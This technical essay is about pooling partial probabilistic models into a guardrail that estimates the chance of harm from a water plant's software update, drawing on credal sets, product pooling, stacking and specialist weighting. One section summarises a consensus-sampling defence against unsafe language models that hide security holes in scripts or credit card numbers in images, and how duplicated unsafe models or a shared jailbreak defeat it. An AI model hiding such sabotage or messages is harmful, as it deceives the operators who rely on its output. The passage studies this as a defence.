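Harm is usually a yes-or-no event, for which the plain product can fail with only a few experts. Three reports of a 0.30 probability of harm multiply to 0.073 after normalization. Geometric pooling would leave them at 0.30, and the committee machine with a prior of 0.01 would raise them to 0.999. The plain product gives the lowest figure because leaving out the prior amounts to assuming a prior of 0.50, as with the plant's two reports earlier.

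Cao and Fleet describe each expert in a product as holding "veto" power, because one very low probability is enough to make the product low. Geometric pooling weakens the veto without removing it. Suppose we add a fourth report, of one in a million, to the three reports of 0.30. With equal weights, the geometric pool falls to about 0.016, which is below the limit of 0.05, so the guardrail allows the update. The linear pool falls only to 0.225. Any fourth report below about 1 in 10,000 would also bring the geometric pool under the limit. With the one-in-a-million report included, it would take six reports of 0.30 to keep the geometric pool above the limit.

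Few models have enough evidence to support a probability of harm as low as one in a million. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harm is below that level would take roughly 3 million updates with no harm. A model based on only 200 harmless updates can still output one in a million, because a neural network may extrapolate poorly or a programmer may have chosen that value to avoid using zero.

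Hinton cites a result in favor of geometric pooling. The pool's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth is never greater than the experts' average divergence. The gain is log(1/Z), so it is largest when the experts disagree. But the geometric pool can still do badly when one expert is far off. If harm follows in the example, the four experts have an average logarithmic loss of 4.36 and the geometric pool has 4.11, but the linear pool has 1.49.

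Together, experts can also rule out every outcome. Hinton suggests picturing a product as a process in which every expert draws an outcome at random, and all of them draw again until their outcomes match. If no outcome is possible under every expert, the process never ends, Z is zero, and the product is undefined.

If only one outcome has a nonzero probability under every expert, the product gives it a probability of 1, even if every expert rates it unlikely. Lotfi Zadeh described this problem in 1979 with two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. At the plant, one model might give a 0.99 probability that an update stops the pumps and 0.01 that it bursts a pipe, while another gives 0.99 that the pumps run normally and 0.01 that a pipe bursts. A burst pipe is the only outcome with a nonzero probability under both models, so its probability under the product is 1.

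Engineers often prevent zeros by giving every outcome a small minimum probability, but the choice of minimum can then determine the result. If each model's zero is raised to 0.0001, with the difference taken from its most likely outcome, the product gives a burst pipe a probability of 0.34. With a minimum of 0.001, the probability falls to 0.048 and the guardrail allows the update. Linear pooling gives 0.01 in every version. None of these figures is very trustworthy, because at least one of the models must be badly wrong. A very small Z is a useful sign of this, and a guardrail that multiplies probabilities should record Z before rescaling, because rescaling hides it.

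### Multiplying diffusion models

Products are also popular with *diffusion models*, which generate images, molecules or predicted movements by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, a network estimates the *score*, the direction in which the logarithm of the probability rises fastest. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so it seems one could sample from the product of two diffusion models by adding their scores.

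Adding the models' scores gives the score of their product only when no noise is left, because noising two distributions and then multiplying them differs from multiplying them and then adding noise. Suppose two models both give the rise in pressure a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their product has a variance of 0.5, and adding noise with a variance of 1 would raise that to 1.5. If each model is noised separately, both have a variance of 2, and their product has a variance of 1. The added scores therefore point too strongly toward the center at every noisy step. The usual random sampler, starting from heavy noise and taking very small steps, ends with a variance of 0.33 instead of 0.5. The estimated chance of a rise above 2 bar is then 0.0003 instead of 0.0023.

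Yilun Du and colleagues analyzed this error in 2023 and proposed a sampler that takes many small random moves at each noise level until its samples match the product at that level, then continues to the next. If the networks estimate probabilities up to a constant, and not only scores, the sampler can also reject bad moves. In 2025, Marta Skreta and colleagues published a different correction, which runs many samples at once, gives each a weight for the error built up so far, and copies or discards samples according to their weights. Both methods need more computation. They sample the product more faithfully but don't make the product itself a better estimate, so any veto in the original models remains.

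### World models built from small programs

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a product of experts that is closer to a collection of partial theories. Its experts are small Python programs, each describing one regularity in a video game. One program might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that a player on a platform who moves left has a horizontal velocity of −2.

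A language model, GPT-4o, writes the programs. It receives a short stretch of recorded play, proposes causes for the changes, and turns each cause into code. The system then converts each program's output into a probability distribution with a peak at the predicted value and a little noise elsewhere, so that no value has a probability of zero. The prediction for the next moment is

P(next) = (1/Z) × P₁(next)^θ₁ × … × Pₙ(next)^θₙ.

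The programs are written separately, but the system fits their weights θ together to maximize the probability of the recorded play, with a penalty on large weights. It deletes programs whose weights fall below 0.01 and repeats the process as new recordings arrive. Z is easy to compute because the system treats all object attributes as independent of one another, given the history of the game.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on rearranged versions of both. The system started from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames, and a planner then used the learned model to choose moves. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, in a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score stays at zero unless the player reaches a key.

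| Agent | Pong | Pong, rearranged | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder, one large program, with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves directly | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

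The product was the only method that reached the key, although the planner succeeded in just 5 of 9 attempts at the original game. The world model for that game had more than 4,000 lines of code, compared with under 100 for WorldCoder. On random test frames from Montezuma's Revenge, the product predicted the whole next frame correctly only 31 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for WorldCoder. Both systems also used software to identify the objects on the screen, and the researchers had to repair that software by hand for each game.

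The system also learns hard constraints, which rule out physically impossible scenes. Without them, the planner reached the key in 2 of 9 attempts instead of 5, but the accuracy of the next-frame predictions fell only from 31 to 30 percent. Nine attempts are too few to measure the effect well, but the result is directly relevant to safety because it fits a general problem, which is that errors that ruin a plan can have little effect on average accuracy.

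When a program doesn't apply, it gives every possible value the same probability, so multiplying by its prediction doesn't change the result of combining the others. If no program applies, the combined prediction is uniform, which amounts to a prior that nobody has estimated. The probability of harm then depends on how the designer listed the outcomes. It would be 0.50 if harm were a yes-or-no attribute, and the guardrail would block everything, but it would be 0.001 if harm were one of 1,000 possible values, and the guardrail would block nothing.

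Training the weights together solves the problem of overlapping evidence, but it can remove the only warning about a rare or unseen harm. Suppose an engineer adds a correct program about a pump failure that has never occurred. The program's condition is never met in the recordings, so the program can't make them more probable. The penalty then pushes its weight to zero, and the system deletes it.

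### Rare harms that most experts have never seen

For most rare harms, nearly all the experts will abstain or lack relevant training. Suppose the plant has 20 models and the prior probability of a certain accident is 0.001. One model contains the mechanism that causes the accident and assigns it a probability of 0.40. The other 19 have no relevant evidence, so they should output the prior, but small training errors might lead them all to output 0.0005.

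| Rule | Other 19 report 0.001 | Other 19 report 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Geometric, equal weights | 0.0014 | 0.0007 |
| Committee machine | 0.40 | 0.000001 |
| Robust machine, entropy weights | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Geometric, weights by divergence from the prior | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Linear pooling makes it hard for one model to veto the others, but here it averages the warning with the uninformed models' estimates, which brings the probability of an accident below the limit of 0.05. The committee machine gives the right answer if the uninformed models report exactly the prior. If their estimates are all slightly too low, it counts the errors as 19 independent pieces of evidence against an accident.

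The robust machine can fail on rare events because it weights each expert by its drop in entropy. A drop is a reasonable sign that a Gaussian process has learned something, since a Gaussian process never becomes less certain when it receives data. But the best evidence about a rare event can make an expert less certain. If it raises a model's probability of the event from 0.001 to 0.40, the model's entropy rises and its weight, which can't be negative, is zero.

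Cao and Fleet also mention weighting each expert by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its prediction and its prior, but they left this for later work. In this example the measure suits a guardrail. The warning has a divergence of 2.09 and each of the other reports at most 0.00015, so after rescaling the warning has nearly all the weight. The measure also gives alarms more weight than reassurance, because a model with a prior of 0.001 can't diverge much from it by predicting a lower probability. However, a broken model that gave a baseless 0.40 would dominate in the same way. Cao and Fleet make a similar point about their own weights, cautioning that an expert that has moved away from its prior may still be wrong.

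Roche's more selective method lets an expert's weight differ from one outcome to another. A model that has learned what its readings look like in normal operation and during minor faults, but not during an accident, gets no weight on the accident. The method compares every outcome with a reference outcome, and the choice of reference can greatly change the result. Suppose the priors are 0.90 for normal operation, 0.09 for a minor fault and 0.01 for an accident, and a new reading is 20 times as likely during a minor fault as in normal operation. With normal operation as the reference, the probability of an accident falls to 0.004. With a minor fault as the reference, it rises to 0.069. The model has no information about accidents, so the difference comes from an assumption about whether an accident would look more like normal operation or a minor fault.

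Each model therefore needs to supply both a probability and an indication of whether its data or mechanisms cover the harm in question, so that the guardrail can distinguish a finding of low risk from a lack of information. Products remain useful for routine variables on which many experts have evidence, such as pressure, flow and alarm times. For the harm itself, the pool should include only models that cover it, and a low probability should count as reassurance only if the model could realistically have detected the danger.

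## Giving a range or refusing to answer

A guardrail can report a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The water plant's software and operations models, which cover faults (F) and missed alarms (M), together allow any probability of harm (H) from 0 to 0.10. If the guardrail reports only 0.02, readers cannot tell whether that figure is based on hundreds of joint records or none.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the problem with two coins. If about half of 100 tosses of the first coin came up heads, the next toss has about a 0.50 probability of heads. Someone who knows nothing about the second coin might also say 0.50, for lack of a reason to favor either side. Ranges distinguish the two cases, with 0.50 for the first coin and 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single numbers reply that these reflect the difference too, because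 one more toss would hardly change the first probability but would change the second a lot. That is true, but a guardrail compares only the current probability with its limit, so it would treat the two coins alike.

Giving a range is not always worth the extra work. Steinhauer compared one precise rule for combining evidence with two that produce ranges, using a score that accounts for imprecision, and the precise rule did about as well. But that experiment combined independent pieces of evidence, whereas we don't know whether faults and missed alarms at the plant are independent.

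### Partial theories as sets of distributions

A *credal set*, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a set of probability distributions that an analyst keeps together because the evidence does not single one out. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest:

lower(H) = min P(H) and upper(H) = max P(H), over all P in the set.

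It follows that upper(H) = 1 − lower(not H). The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote an influential 1991 book on the subject, interpreted these numbers as betting prices. The lower probability is the most someone would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would sell one for. With the plant's two models, that person would pay nothing for a ticket on harm and would not sell one for less than 0.10. Between those prices they would decline to bet, whereas someone with a single probability would accept at least one side of the bet at any price.

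We can turn any partial theory into a credal set without filling its gaps. The software model becomes the set of all joint distributions in which P(F) is 0.10. Since harm requires a fault, the upper probability of harm in this set is 0.10. The operations model becomes the set of all distributions in which P(M) is 0.20, so its upper probability of harm is 0.20. A theory that covers nothing becomes the set of all distributions, so including it in an intersection changes nothing. Bayes' rule, by contrast, would favor it over every theory that made a prediction.

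Analysts can combine two credal sets, such as two teams' ranges for the probability of a fault, in three ways. Intersecting keeps the distributions that are in both sets, uniting keeps those in either, and mixing averages one distribution from each set with fixed weights.

| Operation | Ranges 0.05–0.15 and 0.10–0.30 | Ranges 0.05–0.10 and 0.22–0.30 | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersecting | 0.10–0.15 | Empty | Both teams are right |
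| Uniting | 0.05–0.30 | 0.05–0.10 or 0.22–0.30 | At least one team is right |
| Mixing equally | 0.075–0.225 | 0.135–0.20 | One team is right, and each is equally likely to be |

When the teams conflict, mixing gives only figures that both have ruled out. Intersecting has an advantage when theories share evidence, because intersecting a set with itself leaves it unchanged. A constraint that reaches the guardrail twice therefore has the same effect as one that reaches it once.

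*Combination of Upper and Lower Probabilities* (2013) allows intersecting or uniting sets only when they describe the same context. If one team studied this vendor's updates and the other studied every vendor's, neither operation is justified. De Cooman and Troffaes add that the result should not depend on the order in which experts' assessments are combined. Intersecting and uniting meet this condition, but repeated equal mixing does not, because the last set added gets half the weight.

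When sources conflict strongly, Destercke and Antoine point out, their intersection is often empty and their union is often too wide to be useful. They discuss a compromise based on *maximal coherent subsets*, which are groups of sources that can all be right at once, but where adding any other source would create a contradiction. The analyst intersects the sets within each group and then takes the union of the results. The plant's three models form two groups. Together, the software and operations models allow a harm probability from 0 to 0.10, while the operations model and the incident records together allow only 0.20. The combined answer is therefore "0 to 0.10, or 0.20". The coherent repair from earlier, 0.15, lies in the gap between 0.10 and 0.20.

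Some theorists add every mixture of the distributions in the set, which makes the set *convex*. Kyburg and Pittarelli object that this can cause needless indecision. Suppose one theory implies that any harm will come through the pumps, and another that it will come through the chlorine dosing. Under the first theory, the best plan is to send the whole repair crew to the pumps, and under the second, it is to send them all to the dosing equipment. Splitting the crew may be best only under a mixture, so adding mixtures gives the owner another option to consider. But splitting the crew may be a sensible hedge when nobody knows which theory is right. The dispute matters little for a guardrail that uses only upper probabilities, because adding mixtures never changes an event's highest or lowest probability.

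### Learning from incomplete models

A learner can also use credal sets in place of complete theories. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, defines an *incomplete model* as a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. For example, an incomplete model might contain every distribution over sequences of zeros and ones in which every second digit repeats the one before it, leaving the other digits open.

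Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecasting method whose forecasts, with probability 1, get ever closer to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. This holds even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing whatever the models leave open.

This theorem avoids two assumptions that made Bayesian averaging unsuitable for partial theories. The list does not need to contain a complete true theory, and more than one model on it can be right. The plant could list the software and operations models separately, and the forecasts would eventually be consistent with both.

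The proof uses an imaginary betting market in which the forecasts serve as prices. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets are profitable on average if the model is true and the forecast departs from it. A fixed-point theorem shows that some set of prices always leaves the gamblers as a group with no net profit, which limits how much any one of them can win in total. If the forecasts kept departing from a true model, that model's gamblers would eventually win more than this limit, so the departures must die out.

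The theorem does not establish how long this takes, and Kosoy leaves aside how much computation the forecasts require. The theorem also doesn't settle anything that the models leave open. If the true probability of harm is 0.09, a forecast of 0.02 still agrees with both the software and operations models, and the forecasts could stay at 0.02 forever unless another model on the list covers how faults and missed alarms are related. The method can't learn from the outcomes of updates that the guardrail blocks, because nobody observes those outcomes.

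Kosoy and Alexander Appel later extended the idea from forecasts to decisions in *infra-Bayesianism*. To score a plan, this theory takes the worst expected result under each hypothesis and averages these results using the hypotheses' prior weights. Suppose one hypothesis joins the software and operations models, another consists of the incident records, and each has a weight of one half. The worst-case harm probabilities for installing the update are 0.10 and 0.20, so the average is 0.15. Partial hypotheses can therefore be included in the average even when they don't give a single harm probability, but someone still has to choose the weights.

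### Acting on a range

The plant must decide whether to install the update even if the probability of harm is known only to be between 0 and 0.10. Suppose harm would be a loss of 100 units and postponing the update a loss of 5. Installing is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 0.05, which is the plant's limit. The guardrail could also refer the decision to an engineer, who spends 1 unit of time finding out the true probability and then makes the better choice.

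| True probability of harm | Install | Block | Ask the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.06 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

A guardrail that uses the upper probability blocks the update. This resembles taking the cautious maximum over plausible theories, except that the theories can be partial. Blocking has the lowest worst-case loss, 5 units, but that loss is unnecessary if the update is harmless.

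The midpoint of the range is 0.05, which does not exceed the limit, so a guardrail that uses the midpoint installs the update, at an expected loss of up to 10. The midpoint is hard to justify because nothing in the evidence favors the middle of the range. It also depends on the scale. If the range started at 0.001 instead of 0, the midpoint would still be about 0.05 when calculated in probabilities, but about 0.01 when calculated in log-odds and converted back to a probability.

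Asking the engineer is never more than 1 unit worse than the best choice, while installing and blocking can each be 5 units worse. Asking is the best option for an owner who wants to avoid large regrets, but only if the engineer can find information the guardrail lacks. Otherwise, the engineer would also be guessing. An engineer also can't review thousands of actions a day.

Levi's own decision rule, *E-admissibility*, permits any action that has the best expected result under at least one distribution in the set. Here it permits installing and blocking but not asking, because the probability of harm is fixed under any single distribution and the engineer's answer would add nothing. The rule therefore does not account for the main reason to ask, that nobody knows which distribution is right.

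A workable policy is to allow an action if its whole range is below the limit, block it if the whole range is above, and otherwise hold it while a person investigates. If waiting is also dangerous, the guardrail should compare the two choices under each distribution instead of comparing their ranges. For example, suppose an alarm problem adds the same unknown amount, between 0 and 0.10, to the risk of both choices, and a security hole in the old software adds 0.02 to the risk of waiting. The ranges are 0 to 0.10 for installing and 0.02 to 0.12 for waiting. They overlap, but waiting is riskier under every distribution.

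### When learning widens the range

New evidence can make a range wider, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This is called *dilation*, and critics often cite it as a reason to reject credal sets. At the plant, the probability of a fault is exactly 0.10, and the probability that the control room is in a state where a fault would go unnoticed is 0.20. The probability of both is somewhere between 0 and 0.10. If an inspector checks the control room and finds it in this state, dividing by 0.20 gives a fault probability between 0 and 0.50. If the inspector finds that it isn't, the range is 0 to 0.125.

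If the plant accepted fault probabilities up to 0.12, the guardrail would allow the update before the inspection and block it afterwards, whatever the inspector found. The owner might then be better off paying to avoid the inspection. The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that this shows something is wrong with the original figure, because anyone who knows that their probability will become a wide range should already have that range.

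Defenders of credal sets reply that the range widens because we don't know how the events are related. Pedersen and Wheeler stress in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation cannot happen if the events are known to be independent. At the plant, the probability of a fault would then be 0.10 after either finding. Nielsen and Stewart showed in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that Pedersen and Wheeler's general account of when dilation occurs is wrong, but the point about independence follows from earlier work by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman.

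*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives a similar diagnosis, using a clinical trial that randomly assigns two patients to different treatments. Before the assignment, each patient has an even chance of improving more than the other. Afterwards, the first patient's chance could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows how the treatments compare. The exact one-half chance came from the symmetry of the trial, not from knowledge of the treatments.

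The two ranges at the plant are also linked. If a fault has probability 0.50 when the control room would miss it, it must have probability 0 when the control room would catch it. A plan to install the update whatever the inspector finds has a fault probability of 0.10 under every distribution, so judging the whole plan in advance removes the incentive to avoid the inspection. Ignoring the result is still unwise, because the probability of a fault may rise from 0.10 to 0.50 after a bad finding.

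Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, consider two other ways to avoid dilation, which are changing how the set is updated and allowing only sets that can't dilate. The usual method updates every distribution by Bayes' rule and takes the new lowest and highest values. Gong and Meng compare it with two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule, and find that one can widen a range that the other narrows. Neither alternative would help at the plant, because the three rules give different results only when the probability of the evidence is a range, and here it is exactly 0.20. Restricting the sets would require an assumption about how faults and missed alarms are related, which is unknown at the plant.

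### Ranges that never narrow

A probability range that starts at 0 to 1 stays there under Bayes' rule unless the evidence is conclusive, because for any final probability, the range contains a starting probability that leads to it. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that this problem, called *belief inertia*, is quite general. Without conclusive evidence, a guardrail that started from complete ignorance and used upper probabilities would block every action.

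Walley accepted this result as a consequence of starting with no information, and recommended a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1. If the plant's probability of harm starts between 0.01 and 0.99, evidence that cuts the odds 10,000-fold brings the upper limit down to about 0.01. But the final range depends on the starting limits, which someone has to choose. With a starting upper limit of 0.9999, the same evidence would bring it down only to 0.50. Another proposal is to drop distributions that gave very low probability to what happened, though this could also remove a correct warning about a rare accident.

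Even ranges based on real data can be too wide to use. If an accident needs ten steps, each with a probability of 0.80 on its own, and nothing is known about how the steps are related, its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.80. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that such ranges lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that being unable to rank two options is sometimes the correct response to the evidence. This reasonably defends ranges as descriptions of belief, but a guardrail still has to allow or block the action.

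A better reply for a guardrail is that the range shows what to measure. With a fault probability of 0.10, the update meets the limit of 0.05 as long as the operators miss no more than half of all faults, so the plant doesn't need to know the exact miss rate. Catching the fault in five out of five realistic drills would rule out a miss rate above one half with 95 percent confidence. The drills would have to reproduce everything a faulty update might do, including corrupting the alarms.

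Worst-case rules can also be too cautious about sequences of actions. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Someone who judges each bet separately by its worst case refuses both, although together they win 5 for certain. Similarly, a guardrail that checks one action at a time could block two valve movements that are each dangerous alone but safe as a pair. It can avoid this by evaluating the pair as one plan.

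### Who may add a theory

The guardrail's range also depends on who can contribute theories. If the guardrail unites credal sets and acts on the upper probability, a single theory that predicts disaster from every action can stop the plant. If it intersects them, a false theory can remove a real danger from the range. For example, if the vendor submits a theory that operators catch 95 percent of faults, the upper probability of harm falls from 0.10 to 0.005, and the guardrail allows the update. The plant should therefore be especially strict about theories that narrow the range, and ask for data that the vendor didn't collect.

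*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses a related problem, in which some of the AI models that contribute to an answer may be unsafe and nobody knows which. Suppose the plant uses several language models to write the script that installs the update. One of them might hide a security hole in the script that no inspection would reveal. Picking a model at random would sometimes select the unsafe one.

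*Consensus sampling* takes k models, an assumed number s of safe ones, and a number of rounds R. In each round, it picks a model at random, has it write a script, and calculates the probability that every model would have written the same script. It accepts the script with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the method accepts nothing in R rounds, it refuses to answer. With three models, two of them assumed safe, a script that the models give probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 has a 90 percent chance of acceptance. If the unsafe model gives a booby-trapped script a probability of 0.50 and the others give it 0.0001 each, the script's chance of acceptance is 0.06 percent.

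The probability of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average for the s safest models. In any round, the chance of drawing a given script is the average of the probabilities the k models give it. Multiplying this by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest of those probabilities, which can't be more than the average for the safe models. Adding this up over R rounds gives the bound. Kalai and colleagues also show that the unsafe models have no more influence than someone who may choose one of R scripts written by the safe models, or refuse them all.

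How often the method refuses depends on the *overlap* among the safe models, which is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smallest probability that any safe model gives each output. The overlap ranges from 0 for models that never produce the same output to 1 for identical models. If a majority of the models are safe, the probability of refusing is at most (1 − overlap/s)^R, where s is the number of safe models and R is the number of rounds. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, this limit is 35 percent after 10 rounds and 10 percent after 22. But using 22 rounds also raises the limit on risk to 22 times the risk of the safe models.

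Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would use the unsafe one a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number, and its refusal rate fell from 37 percent with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12 percent. The test was also easy, because both safe sources were the same image model and so overlapped completely. Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, since small differences in style add up. Overlap is more likely for short answers, such as yes or no.

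The method also depends on who can add models. Someone could add two copies of the unsafe model to the original three while s stays at 2. The limit on risk would still hold, but if the three unsafe models give zero probability to every safe script, the method can only refuse. It also fails if the supposedly safe models share a weakness, such as a prompt that makes them all misbehave.

Consensus sampling produces a script or a refusal, not a probability of harm. It could help the plant obtain a safer script, but the guardrail would still have to estimate the risk of running it. Using the same formula to combine harm estimates would be a mistake, because it largely ignores a high probability that only one model gives. That is a sensible precaution against sabotage when choosing a script, but not when estimating a rare harm. For example, if one model gives harm a probability of 0.40 and two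 others give 0.001, the formula with s at 2 gives about 0.001 after rescaling, so the 0.40 has almost no effect.

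## Setting weights and testing the result

Linear and geometric pooling both need a weight for each model, and the water plant examples have mostly used equal weights. An owner with records of past updates can choose better weights by checking how well each model predicted those updates, which requires a way to score forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. If a forecast gives probability p(k) to each outcome k, and outcome j happens, the two best-known rules are

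quadratic score = 2p(j) − Σ p(k)²,

logarithmic score = ln p(j).

Higher scores are better under both rules. The quadratic score is 1 minus the Brier score, with the Brier score summed over all outcomes. Both rules are *proper*, so forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

The quadratic and logarithmic scores penalize errors in small probabilities very differently. Suppose harm follows 1 percent of updates and a model predicts 0.1 percent. Under the quadratic score, the average penalty for this error is the same as for predicting 50.9 percent when the truth is 50 percent. Under the logarithmic score, it is almost 90 times as large as the penalty for that second error. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) treat the choice of score as a value judgment about which probabilities count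 as far apart. A guardrail has to distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent, so the logarithmic score suits it better.

### Fitting weights to held-out data

Bayesian averaging sets weights by asking how probable each model is, given that one of them is true. *Stacking* asks which mixture of the models predicts best. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing observation. After doing this for all the observations, the analyst chooses the weights that maximize

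Σ ln(w₁p₁(yᵢ) + … + wₙpₙ(yᵢ)),

where pₖ(yᵢ) is model k's probability for observation i when it has learned only from the others. No weight may be negative, and the weights add up to one.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, compared stacking with Bayesian averaging on data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidate models had the same variance and whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none was right. As data accumulate, Bayesian averaging puts all its weight on the model with mean 3. Stacking keeps a mixture, and over 500 simulations it had the better logarithmic score except in very small samples. With unlimited data, stacking would put about 0.62 of the weight on the model with mean 3 and 0.38 on the model with mean 4. Its average score would then be 0.01 below the true distribution's, compared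 with 0.08 below for Bayesian averaging.

Bayesian averaging also did badly in a test that should have favored it. Yao and colleagues applied each method to 15 regression models, the largest of which was true. In large samples, almost every method found the true model, but Bayesian averaging did not, because its weights depend heavily on the prior on each model's parameters. Making that prior ten times wider may hardly change a model's predictions, yet it cuts the model's posterior about tenfold.

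Stacking has weaknesses that matter at the plant. Its weights are unstable in small samples, and Yao and colleagues found that their shortcut for the leave-one-out calculation performed poorly with fewer than about five observations per parameter. Every model must also predict the same observations. The weights are chosen only to improve predictions of the recorded data. The silent-alarm theory might make the same predictions as the routine theory for every ordinary day, and then the records would give no basis for choosing its weight.

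### Matching the pool to the score

Neyman and Roughgarden match each proper scoring rule to one pooling rule. For a yes-or-no event, a forecast's score difference is the score it would get if harm followed minus the score it would get otherwise. The pooled forecast is the one whose score difference equals the weighted average of the models' score differences. For a forecast p, this difference is 4p − 2 under the quadratic score, which gives linear pooling, and the log-odds under the logarithmic score, which gives geometric pooling.

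The matched pool beats the models' average score by the same amount whether or not harm occurs, and no other forecast guarantees a larger gain. For the plant's reports of 0.02 and 0.20, the linear pool is 0.11, which beats their average quadratic score by 0.016. The geometric pool is 0.067, which beats their average logarithmic score by 0.053. Geometric pooling is still not the best choice for every guardrail that uses the logarithmic score. With one report of one in a million and three of 0.30, the linear pool lost far less than the geometric pool if harm followed.

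The match is more useful for learning weights. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the matched pool's score is a concave function of the weights, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. After each outcome, the analyst can move the weights a small step in the direction that would have improved the score. The *regret* is the total score lost compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight. For a bounded score, m models and T forecasts, it is at most 3√m × M × √T, where M limits how steeply the score can change. The average regret per forecast therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows, even if an adversary picks the forecasts and the outcomes.

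For rare harms, that guarantee is very weak. With three models and the quadratic score, the bound on regret is still about 0.07 per forecast after 10,000 forecasts. If 1 percent of updates cause harm, someone who always answers 1 percent does only 0.02 per forecast worse than perfect foresight. The bound falls below 0.02 only after more than 100,000 forecasts. Actual regret may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

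The logarithmic score is unbounded, so it needs a separate theorem. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret for geometric pooling against an unrestricted adversary. The adversary only has to make the model with the most weight give a tiny probability to something that then happens. The pooled probability reflects much of that error, and the loss can be too large to recover. If every model is calibrated, however, the paper's algorithm has expected regret that grows no faster than √T × log T. This result also holds if models understate probabilities by no more than some constant factor, but for rare harms the owner cannot confirm even this weaker condition. Linear pooling has an advantage here, because older algorithms learn its weights under the logarithmic score without assuming calibration.

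### Models that cover only some questions

Partial theories often apply only in some circumstances, so the rest of the time they make no forecast to score. In *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, Freund, Schapire and colleagues call such models specialists. They call a specialist awake when it makes a forecast and asleep when it doesn't. For the logarithmic score, their algorithm works as follows.

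1. Give every specialist a starting weight, with the weights adding up to one.
2. In each round, average the forecasts of the awake specialists, in proportion to their weights.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each awake specialist's weight by the probability it gave to that outcome, and divide by the probability the average gave to it.
4. Leave the sleeping specialists' weights alone.

Suppose the plant wants to predict whether operators will have to undo an update. A records model always makes a forecast, a night model only for night installations, and a controller model only for old controllers. Each model starts with a weight of one third.

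| Round | Forecasts | Average | Undone? | New weights: records, night, controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, new controller | Records 0.20, night 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 |
| Day, old controller | Records 0.20, controller 0.50 | 0.40 | No | 0.22, 0.50, 0.28 |
| Night, old controller | Records 0.20, night 0.60, controller 0.50 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.09, 0.62, 0.29 |

Each time a specialist is awake, the logarithm of its weight changes by its logarithmic score minus the average's. A weight can never exceed one, so a specialist's total score over the rounds when it is awake can't beat the average's by more than ln(1/starting weight), which is 1.10 here. The night model's lead after three rounds is 0.62. The limit holds for every specialist at once and for any sequence of events, without assuming that only one specialist is right.

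The algorithm also removes the bias that made Bayes' rule favor whichever theory covered less data. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, explain that it treats a sleeping specialist as if it had predicted the average, so abstaining doesn't change its weight. They use the same idea to add new models at any time, treating each one as asleep until it is added. A warning about conditions that have never occurred at the plant therefore keeps its weight until they do.

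The specialists must all forecast the same event, so the software and operations models still have to be joined first. The result is a weighted average of the specialists' forecasts, so no weights could raise it above 0.60 in the third round, even if night work and an old controller make each other more dangerous.

### Markets among partial reasoners

A market can combine the knowledge of traders who each know about only a few claims. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary market to assign probabilities to logical and mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A share in a claim pays 1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the claim's probability. Suppose two claims are priced at 0.20 and 0.30, and a trader knows only that at least one of them must be true. Buying a share in each costs 0.50 and pays at least 1, so the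 trader can profit without knowing which claim is true.

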